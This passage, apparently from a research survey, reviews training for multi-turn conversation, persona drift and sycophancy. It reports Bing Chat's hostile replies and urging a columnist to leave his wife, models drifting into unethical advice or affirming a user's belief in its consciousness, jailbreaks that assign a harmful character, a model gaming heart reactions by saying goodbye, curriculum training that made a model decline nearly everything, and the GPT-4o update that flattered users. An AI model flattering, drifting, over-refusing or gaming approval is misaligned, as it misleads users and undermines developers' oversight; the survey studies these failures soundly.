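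They added the conversations to the tuning of Olmo 3 7B at two stages, instruction tuning and preference tuning. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The third column below shows what share of the gap to 50% the added data closed.

| Training data | Wins against own single-prompt reply | Gap closed | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction tuning | 30.1% | – | 66.7 |
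| With 10,000 synthetic conversations | 42.9% | 64% | 61.4 |
| Preference tuning on single turns | 35.0% | – | 68.0 |
| With 10,000 synthetic conversations | 41.2% | 41% | 68.3 |
| With 20,000, some from a model playing the user | 44.2% | 61% | 68.0 |

Instruction tuning on the new data closed more of the gap but lowered the score on the Massive Multitask Language Understanding knowledge test by five points. Preference tuning avoided that loss, and Graf and colleagues recommend it unless the model that writes the training replies is very strong.

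To test how much of this gain came from the extra turns, the researchers cut a mixed set of conversations down to the first message and its reply. Instruction tuning on these single-turn exchanges still raised the score from 30.1% to 40.2%, compared with 41.9% for the full conversations. On this measure, most of the gain came from having more chat examples of any kind.

Extra turns look more useful on their other measure, which compares a model's replies, in conversation and to single prompts, with the same GPT-4 answers. Preference tuning on the leftover single-turn data widened the gap between the two settings from 5.4 to 11.5 points, because replies to single prompts improved and replies in conversation hardly did. With full conversations the gap was 6.2 points, and with twice as many it fell to 1.3. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

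### CollabLLM: rewarding what happens later

TurnWise changes the examples. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward instead. When the model proposes a reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and the conversation continues for a few turns. The software does this several times, scores each finished conversation, and gives the reply the average:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\,S - \min(\lambda n, 1) + J\,\big]$$

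Here $m$ is the proposed reply and $f$ is a simulated future. $S$ measures success at the task, $n$ is the number of tokens, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $J$ is a model judge's score for how engaging the conversation was. Simulating two further turns gave a good balance between accuracy and the amount of computation.

In one of their test conversations, which closely resembles the budget example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one immediately and, without being asked, converts everything to lower case and deletes common words. The user objects, and the final program still fails. The trained model first asks how the user wants the text split and how to handle errors, and its program passes every test. A judge that scored only the first replies rated the untrained model's higher, but the reward based on simulated futures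 was clearly higher for the trained model's question.

The team tuned Llama-3.1-8B and tested it with simulated users on three tasks: reproducing magazine-style articles, writing programs and solving hard maths problems. They compared the tuned model with the original and with a copy of the original whose prompt encouraged it to ask questions.

| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
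| Articles (overlap with the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted copy. The absolute gains are two to four points, from a low base. In maths, the gain amounts to about eight more problems solved out of 200.

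The study with people is more encouraging. In it, 201 paid participants each used one of the three assistants to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People spent 10.4% less time than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one, which asked many unnecessary questions. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. Some participants still complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given, which suggests that a model can learn to ask questions but still lose track of the answers.

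### Holding back, and letting go of old answers

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested CollabLLM on requests split into pieces and found no improvement. CollabLLM solved 43.3% of the split maths problems, compared with 44.3% for the original Llama model. In this test the user eventually supplies every fact whether or not the model asks, so skill at asking questions helps less. The model has to use each new fact properly when it arrives.

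Their own method trains that skill directly. They collected conversations in which the model did worse than it did with all the facts in one message, then used reinforcement learning on the last reply. For a reply of $|m|$ tokens, the reward is

$$R = C + \frac{1}{G}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{|m|} p_0(m_t \mid \text{all facts}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/|m|}$$

$C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $G$ is the number of attempts compared at a time during training. The second term is high when the original model would have been likely to write the same reply if given the complete request in one message, so it trains the model to match its own single-turn behaviour. Using the second term alone worked about as well as using both, which matters for tasks that have no answer key.

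Training used only school maths. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the single-turn term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, facts added gradually | 77.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| Maths, user corrects wrong facts | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Programs, requirements added gradually | 37.0% | 47.2% | 55.2% |

The improvement on programs is good evidence that the skill transfers to another kind of task. On the Llama model used in the comparison with CollabLLM, the method raised the score on split maths problems from 44.3% to 65.4% and slightly lowered it on complete ones. But Chen and colleagues chose both the method and the test, and CollabLLM was built for a different purpose.

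*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* rewards the model for not guessing early. In most training conversations, the user reveals all the facts and the model earns a point for the right answer. In a tenth of the conversations, the user withholds some facts and the model earns a point for declining to answer. Training starts with complete problems, moves to problems split into two pieces, and adds another piece whenever the model's average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems. Without these stages, a small model rarely answers correctly in long conversations, so it has little to learn from.

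Before training, Qwen3-8B's score on split requests was 62.6% of its score on complete ones, averaged over four tasks. Training raised this ratio to 75.1%. On database queries, which the training did not include, the model's score on split requests rose from 46.1% to 63.2%. Having the model imitate replies from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro left the ratio almost unchanged, at 62.7%.

The proportion of unanswerable conversations in the training data matters because models learn to decline much more easily than they learn to solve problems. When half the conversations lacked facts needed for an answer, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B correctly declined 92.8% of unanswerable requests, but its ratio on answerable ones fell from 58.8% to 27.4% because it had learned to decline almost everything. Even a correct refusal leaves the user to work out what is missing.

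### Teaching a model which question to ask

Researchers have found several ways to reward models for asking about the specific fact they are missing. *Modeling future conversation turns to teach LLMs to ask clarifying questions*, a 2024 paper summarised in *Let Me Clarify* (2026), scores each question by how accurate the final answer is after a simulated user responds. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a checklist of missing information and gives the model credit for each item its questions cover.

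M R and colleagues tested the idea with real people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details, and trained Qwen3-8B to question a simulated user who knew the full description. They rewarded the model for the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details and the original recovered 27.7%. Without questions, they recovered 13.6% and 14.8%, respectively, so the gain came from better questions, not better guesses.

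In a preregistered study, 76 people then used both models to recreate photographs with an image generator, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images closer to the original. The trained model also generated less than half as many tokens per picture, mostly because it reasoned less before each question. However, its questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers, so having fewer turns didn't reduce how much they read and wrote.

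Both models had to ask a question every turn, so the study doesn't show that the trained model can stop at the right time. In simulations where it could choose, it tended to stop too early and recovered fewer details. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a more extreme case from one training run, in which the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its average reward was still 0.881, so a developer who watched only the average might not have noticed the problem.

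### What a question costs the user

Every question a model asks adds a turn, which on the phone means another few seconds of listening and waiting. Asking more questions doesn't reliably help, either. In the software tasks of *Asking What Matters* (2026), success levelled off as models asked more questions, and users could answer a smaller share of them.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model asks needless questions. After training a CollabLLM model on programming, they gave it questions about short texts, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% before training, but it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. If 20 of every 100 requests were ambiguous, this model would ask about 33 questions, 22 of them unnecessary, and the unnecessary share would be larger if ambiguous requests were rarer.

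Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that somebody could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two-thirds of the recommendations broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that the user could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive.

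People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 in the other group, and accepted 52% of the flawed replies unchanged, compared with 39%. They were most likely to accept a flaw when it concerned a subject the assistant had asked about. They may have accepted more partly because the replies suited their tastes better, since the other group got randomly chosen options. Even so, satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the questions led to a good decision, so a developer should also check that the final answer meets the requirements the user gave at the start.

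### Do the gains reach real users?

Most of these methods train against a simulated user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user, and another was the same model tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

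People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though its score in conversations with that simulated user had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. They preferred the assistant trained with the tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. A larger tuned simulator produced a significantly better assistant, but a larger role-playing model didn't. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* similarly concludes that more capable models don't generally simulate users more faithfully.

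CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and people liked the resulting assistant. Its study differed from Suh and colleagues' in using a larger assistant, a different reward and participants who each rated only one assistant, so both findings can be true. But Suh and colleagues' comparison was more controlled, and in it an assistant that scored much higher with a role-playing simulator was not measurably better for people.

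*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that tuned simulators sound like people but are very bad at sticking to their assigned task. This matters more for a customer-service call than for a blog post, because the reward for the call depends on whether the caller got a particular change made. If developers reward a simulator only for covering its task, it may state the whole task in its first message, which removes the difficulty the assistant was meant to practise.

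Gains also vary between types of task, and practice in conversation evidently isn't enough for some of them. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a simulated customer, and tests the trained models on airline, retail, telecoms and banking tasks. With the paper's best method, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 2.6% to 41.2% on one set of telecoms tasks, but only from 3.1% to 3.4% on banking tasks.

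Researchers tried most of these methods on assistants with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the customer-service work went up to 14 billion, so the size of any gain for a frontier model is unknown. Frontier models could still improve, since GPT-5.5 did much worse on school maths when the request changed over seven messages. The method that uses single-turn answers to guide training might suit such a model well, because its answers to complete requests are almost always right. But a stronger model may gain less from the extra practice, particularly if its developer already trains it on conversations.

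The Olmo team publishes its training data, so outsiders can count the turns in it. For commercial assistants, the available evidence is mostly about their behaviour rather than their training data. Zheng and colleagues cite product documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic for examples of assistants that ask questions before they answer, and OpenAI has said that its newer models ask more follow-up questions about health. A developer could produce that behaviour by training on whole conversations, by training on single-turn examples in which the right reply is a question, or by adding an instruction to the system prompt.

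## Does a model keep its character over a long conversation?

Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. The model may start out polite and cautious, then end up claiming to have feelings or ignoring its developer's instructions. This can happen even when it keeps track of a request for fifty messages. A steady model keeps the same values, manner and self-description and follows its system prompt throughout the conversation.

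### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft discovered this problem in public in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which Microsoft (2023) says it had worked with for months before the model's public release that March. Within days of the chatbot's launch, users were posting hostile replies from it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted one in the title of *Bing*: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". The columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for about two hours, and it told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

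Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its intended tone. Thurrott's *Microsoft Acknowledges Feedback on its New Bing AI Chatbot* reports the company's explanation that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Pretraining makes this copying likely, because in most text an angry message gets an angry answer. That answer then becomes part of the context and makes another one more likely.

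Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* describes Microsoft's response, which was to limit each session to five questions. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports a later increase from six turns to ten, with a cap of 120 a day. The limit cleared the context before much could build up in it, but it also prevented the long conversations some users wanted. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), Microsoft said it had not entirely foreseen people using the chatbot for social entertainment.

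### Finding the assistant inside the network

Bing's users could see only its replies, but *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next while the network processes a token. Each list contains thousands of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers asked whether one direction in that space corresponds to being the assistant. They studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

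The researchers asked each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. For each character, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. A model judge removed the replies in which the model didn't take on the character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also collected replies in which the model answered as itself.

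They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to ones like reviewers and consultants. When each model answered as itself, its replies lay almost at the consultant end. The characters fell in a very similar order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

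For their experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the direction more simply:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$ is the average over the characters it played fully. The vector $v$ is called the Assistant Axis.

To test whether the direction $v$ affects the assistant character or only matches it, researchers added multiples of $v$ to the activations while the models were writing. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally still identified itself as a language model, but when pushed away from the assistant end of $v$, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Pushing further made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

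Part of this axis seems to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, applied it to the pretrained versions, and had those models complete phrases such as "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the assistant end produced more completions about supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer about religious purposes. Tuning apparently builds the assistant from helpful human characters learned in pretraining and adds the fact that it is an AI.

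*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that tuning never fully defines the assistant, so patterns from the training text fill the gaps. A developer may have trained the model thoroughly on how to fix a spreadsheet but hardly at all on how to respond when somebody insists that it is secretly conscious. Such gaps would help explain why the assistant's character is unstable.

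### Which conversations move a model?

Lu and colleagues measured drift by running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with no system prompt. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns as the simulated user. The three models being tested stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing. They moved far from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

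Individual messages asking for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit also kept the model in character. It moved away from that character when users confided something painful, accused it of hiding behind its training, or asked it to write in a particular author's voice.

The model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. These measurements don't fit very well with the idea of "drift", in which a model slides a little further with every turn. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, because it influences what the user writes next.

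A model that drifts from its assistant character can also return to it. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice in that role. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations had returned to the assistant's normal range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

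Distance from the assistant end is a rough warning sign of harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues had Qwen and the other models play a character in one turn, then made a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant end, even though the demon gave more harmful replies.

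In another test conversation, a user kept telling Qwen that it was doing more than matching patterns. Qwen hedged at first. Later, when the user mentioned that their family was worried about them, Qwen called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues then tried to hold models near the assistant end with a method they call activation capping. With $v$ scaled to length one, it changes an activation $h$ to

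$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ lies along the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the activation's value is 7, nothing changes. If its value is 2, the method adds $3v$, which brings it up to 5. The model can still vary in every other direction.

The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The researchers tested these settings on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, in this case by assigning it a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence.

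Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new tests.

More importantly for long conversations, this kind of jailbreak assigns the character in a single message. The evidence on slower changes comes from a few conversations that the researchers replayed with capping on. In a conversation about AI consciousness, the capped Qwen kept hedging and encouraged healthier behaviour. None of the four tests measured creative writing, where a user may well want a convincing villain. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones and didn't write reasoning tokens, so the numbers may not be the same for Claude or ChatGPT.

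### How developers train a character

Capping is applied while the model is running, but developers mostly rely on tuning. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about the character they aim for.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. The 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights (Fortune, 2026). The new one is written mainly for Claude. Anthropic says it uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character. The company is betting that a model trained to reason about values will cope better with new situations than one that only follows rules (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

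That bet matters for steadiness because long conversations often reach situations that no rule anticipated. Fortune reports that Anthropic also wants Claude to have a secure sense of self, partly because it thinks this may affect the model's judgement and safety. Anthropic compares playing other characters to the way people imagine somebody else without forgetting who they are. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that models from 2024 and 2025 fell well short of this.

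*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Model Spec is mainly for human readers. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, so a user can't override the firmest safety rules but can change many defaults. The model may adjust its tone and style when the user's manner suggests it, but it may change how truthful or objective it is only if the user explicitly asks, for instance for a one-sided speech. An August 2026 update added a section on being clear about the model's capabilities and limits.

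Neither document affects a model's behaviour until the model is trained to follow it, for instance through instruction tuning on conversations that show the character, or through a reward signal based on how well replies fit the written principles. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully match the Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answer in training for the wrong reason. The Spec's examples are also short exchanges, so a model could match all of them and still behave differently three hours into a conversation.

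### How long do system-prompt instructions last?

Many companies use the system prompt to give a model a narrower character. A school might set up a tutor that asks questions and never gives away the answer. Such a tutor is useless if it starts giving answers after half an hour.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested how well such characters last. They told seven models to play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 exchanges. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as one for a shortbread recipe. They stopped each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions each time.

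The models played their characters less faithfully as conversations went on, especially when the user kept asking for help with tasks. Their answers to a personality questionnaire also moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. Limited context windows can't explain this, because even the longest conversations fitted easily within them.

These models drifted back to the trained assistant, whereas Lu and colleagues saw models drift away from it. The two results are compatible because practical requests kept models near the assistant end of the axis in Lu and colleagues' study, so a hundred such requests would probably make an assigned character, such as a vampire, fade. The drift back to the assistant also made the models somewhat safer. At first, the assigned characters complied with harmful requests more often than the default assistant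 did, but the models refused more often as the characters faded.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause of drift, attention decay. Attention weights add up to one, so the system prompt competes for attention with every message that follows it. If a model spread its attention evenly, which real models don't, a 300-token prompt would get 10% of it in a 3,000-token context and 0.5% in a 60,000-token one. The best-known evidence, drift within eight exchanges, comes from the much older Llama 2 70B talking to a copy of itself.

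A model can also recall an instruction without following it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) therefore tests the two separately. A developer who checks a model by asking it to repeat its rules could get a perfect answer even though the model has stopped following them.

A model can learn from the conversation to ignore its system instructions. In *IHDec* (2026), models followed system instructions least often in multi-turn conversations where the user contradicted the instructions twice. Once the context contains a reply in the user's preferred format, the model has an example to copy.

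Canaverde, Alves and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which nobody contradicts a standing instruction. For *SEQUOR* (2026), they collected such instructions from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and put them into simulated conversations of 50 turns. Between the first reply and the last, the average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26% with one instruction at the start and by 38% with three. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall, but still lost up to 12% with one instruction and 25% with three.

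When the user replaced the old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level, even though the context was longer by then. So length alone doesn't stop models from following instructions, and how recently the user gave the instruction seems to matter more. But the instructions in this test came from the user, and models may treat a system prompt differently.

Short conversations may cause no trouble. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), which introduced a spoken test, found no meaningful link between the number of turns and performance. Models followed early instructions at least as well when the user's audio was longer. But these conversations used little of the models' context, so we can't infer from them what happens after an hour.

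### Long coding sessions

Programmers work with an assistant for hours at a time. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real Claude Code and OpenAI Codex sessions. Asking the model about itself during a session would have changed the session, so they copied the context at various points, asked a question in the copy and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure.

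When asked "What's your favorite programming language?", a Claude model said after filler that it had no preferences, but after hours of real coding it chose Python. A model judge scored such answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the standard assistant, and the gap was the score after filler minus the score after real work. On one long session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. A September 2026 extension found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and a very small one for GPT-6.

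The gap was present early in the sessions and didn't grow. It remained after compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary. Shuffled text from real sessions had a similar effect to the original text. This looks more like a quick change of manner in response to working material than a slow loss of character. It fits the finding that a model's place on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest message.

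The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge measured an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges from different model families disagreed about the direction of the gap. They agreed on which models changed more. In the 23-model test, every model read a session that Claude had written, so most were reacting to another model's style.

The change had some practical effects. In chats without tools, when the researchers asked for one command and nothing else, the Anthropic models more often added explanations or formatting, and several other companies' models wrote much longer replies. A reminder of about 78 tokens, which described the model as an AI assistant without preferences and showed the right format, largely restored the standard manner. For other strict formats, a reminder that didn't mention the assistant's character worked just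 as well, so the benefit may come from interrupting the conversation.

### When the company replaces the model

A user can also return to the same chat and find a different model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested that they had lost a warmer model, and some compared it to losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and said it would make GPT-5 warmer.

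OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. It later gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. In January it had changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. Users could already choose a basic style and adjust the model's warmth and emoji use. The notes don't link these changes to the protests.

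The protests show that some people cared a great deal about GPT-4o's manner. They don't show how many users minded the change, since people who liked the new model had little reason to complain. They also don't show that GPT-4o's manner was good for users, and OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to the model because it flattered them.

Even users who never chose a particular model often saw changes in the manner of the one they were using. OpenAI announced five adjustments to the tone or style of its Instant models between January and May 2026. When it retired GPT-5.1, existing conversations continued on newer models. The new model may copy its predecessor's manner, as Bing Chat copied its users' tone, or respond in its own, so that the manner changes partway through the conversation.

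### Adapting to the user

A model should adapt its manner to the conversation, as people do all the time without becoming different people. Somebody writing about a dying parent shouldn't get the brisk tone that suits a spreadsheet question, and a user who jokes may want jokes back.

OpenAI's distinction between tone and truthfulness is a sensible way to separate acceptable changes from drift. Suppose a user describes a plan for a café, and the assistant first replies that the rent is too high for the café to make money. After an hour of friendly talk about menus, the assistant can be warmer and more playful. But if it now calls the plan sound, though the rent and expected sales are the same, it has drifted. A developer can test for this by putting the same facts and question into a new chat and comparing the answers. The conclusions should match unless there is a reason for them to differ,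 though a difference in tone is usually fine.

A change that the user or developer requested isn't drift either. If a user asks for a sarcastic pirate, the model should play one, and it has drifted if it goes back to being a polite assistant without being asked. It should still be able to say that it is an AI when someone sincerely wants to know.

Current measurements don't separate these cases well. A kind reply to a grieving user may lie far from the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis even though nothing in it is wrong. Ding and colleagues count naming a favourite programming language as drift because their standard assistant has no preferences, but another developer might want an assistant with opinions. Even so, a model that denies having preferences in one message and names a favourite in another has described itself wrongly at least once.

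## What goes wrong when users' approval becomes a training signal?

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had a character the company hadn't intended. Unlike persona drift, this problem came from training itself. The new version told users they were geniuses and praised bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

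### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Complaints began immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI listed more serious effects: validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

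By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep recent gains in maths, science and coding.

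OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates its models. Staff test many small changes to the tuning separately, then combine the promising ones in a new version. After instruction tuning, reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

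OpenAI then checks the finished version in four ways. It runs offline tests on fixed sets of messages. Expert staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI also runs safety tests for dangerous replies. Finally, in an A/B test, it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, choices between pairs of replies and usage with those of other users.

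The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was common.

It isn't entirely clear how new the use of thumbs data in training was. OpenAI's first account described such ratings as a normal part of teaching its models. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings this way before. This surprised him, since the company had collected them for years. Neither OpenAI account gives the signals' weights or describes a version trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much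 of the flattery the data caused.

### How extra weight on ratings can reverse a preference

Suppose a user pastes in the first chapter of a novel and asks whether it is ready to send to agents. An honest reply praises the dialogue, points out that the opening is slow and recommends another draft. A flattering reply calls the chapter brilliant and tells the user to send it today. Two reward signals score each reply out of 10:

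| Reply | Primary signal, $Q$ | Predicted user rating, $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 5 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 |

If the user rating has weight $w$, the combined reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,Q + w\,U$$

The honest reply gets $8 - 3w$ and the flattering one gets $5 + 4w$, so training favours flattery when $w$ is above 3/7 (about 0.43).

Several harmless-looking changes can add up to the same result. With $w$ at 0.3, the honest reply wins by 7.1 to 6.2. Raising $w$ to 0.4 leaves it ahead by 6.8 to 6.6. If the developer instead keeps $w$ at 0.3 and adds a memory feature that makes flattery more personal, which adds 0.3 points to the flattering reply's score, the honest reply still wins by 7.1 to 6.5. With both changes, the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.8. A team that tested each change separately would have found no problem, which fits OpenAI's description of changes that looked beneficial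 individually.

The user in this example has a personal stake in the answer and rates it before any agent has read the chapter. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the request and labels the reply. Raters who did not write the request can also favour agreement. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites research that traced sycophancy in several companies' assistants partly to human preference judgments, so thumbs data probably amplified an existing tendency.

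### Meta's trial of heart reactions

Meta, unlike OpenAI, published a comparison of different weights on user approval. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward signal. They made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

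| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user greeted it partway through a chat, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which is a problem when an assistant needs more information.

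Han and colleagues write in their summary that the model gained up to 28% more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is generous, since the version with the 28% gain lost 16% on helpfulness. The gain is also small in absolute terms, from about 1 heart per 1,000 replies to 1.28. They didn't measure whether the model agreed with false claims, but they found that its tone became more cheerful. They also found that the heart predictor sometimes penalised proper refusals because users rarely give them hearts.

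### Why OpenAI's checks missed the problem

OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. Its safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, whereas flattery mostly harms people who ask in good faith. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

In the live trial, the version that OpenAI later released, known internally as HH, did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the trial was a poor check on training that had rewarded thumbs-up ratings, because it also measured those ratings. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the trial. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as someone the model encourages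 to stop taking medicine.

The trial may have measured average preferences correctly despite the complaints after release, which came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Most other users may have enjoyed the new version or noticed no difference. If the trial was right, OpenAI's mistake was to treat users' approval as evidence that the model was good for them.

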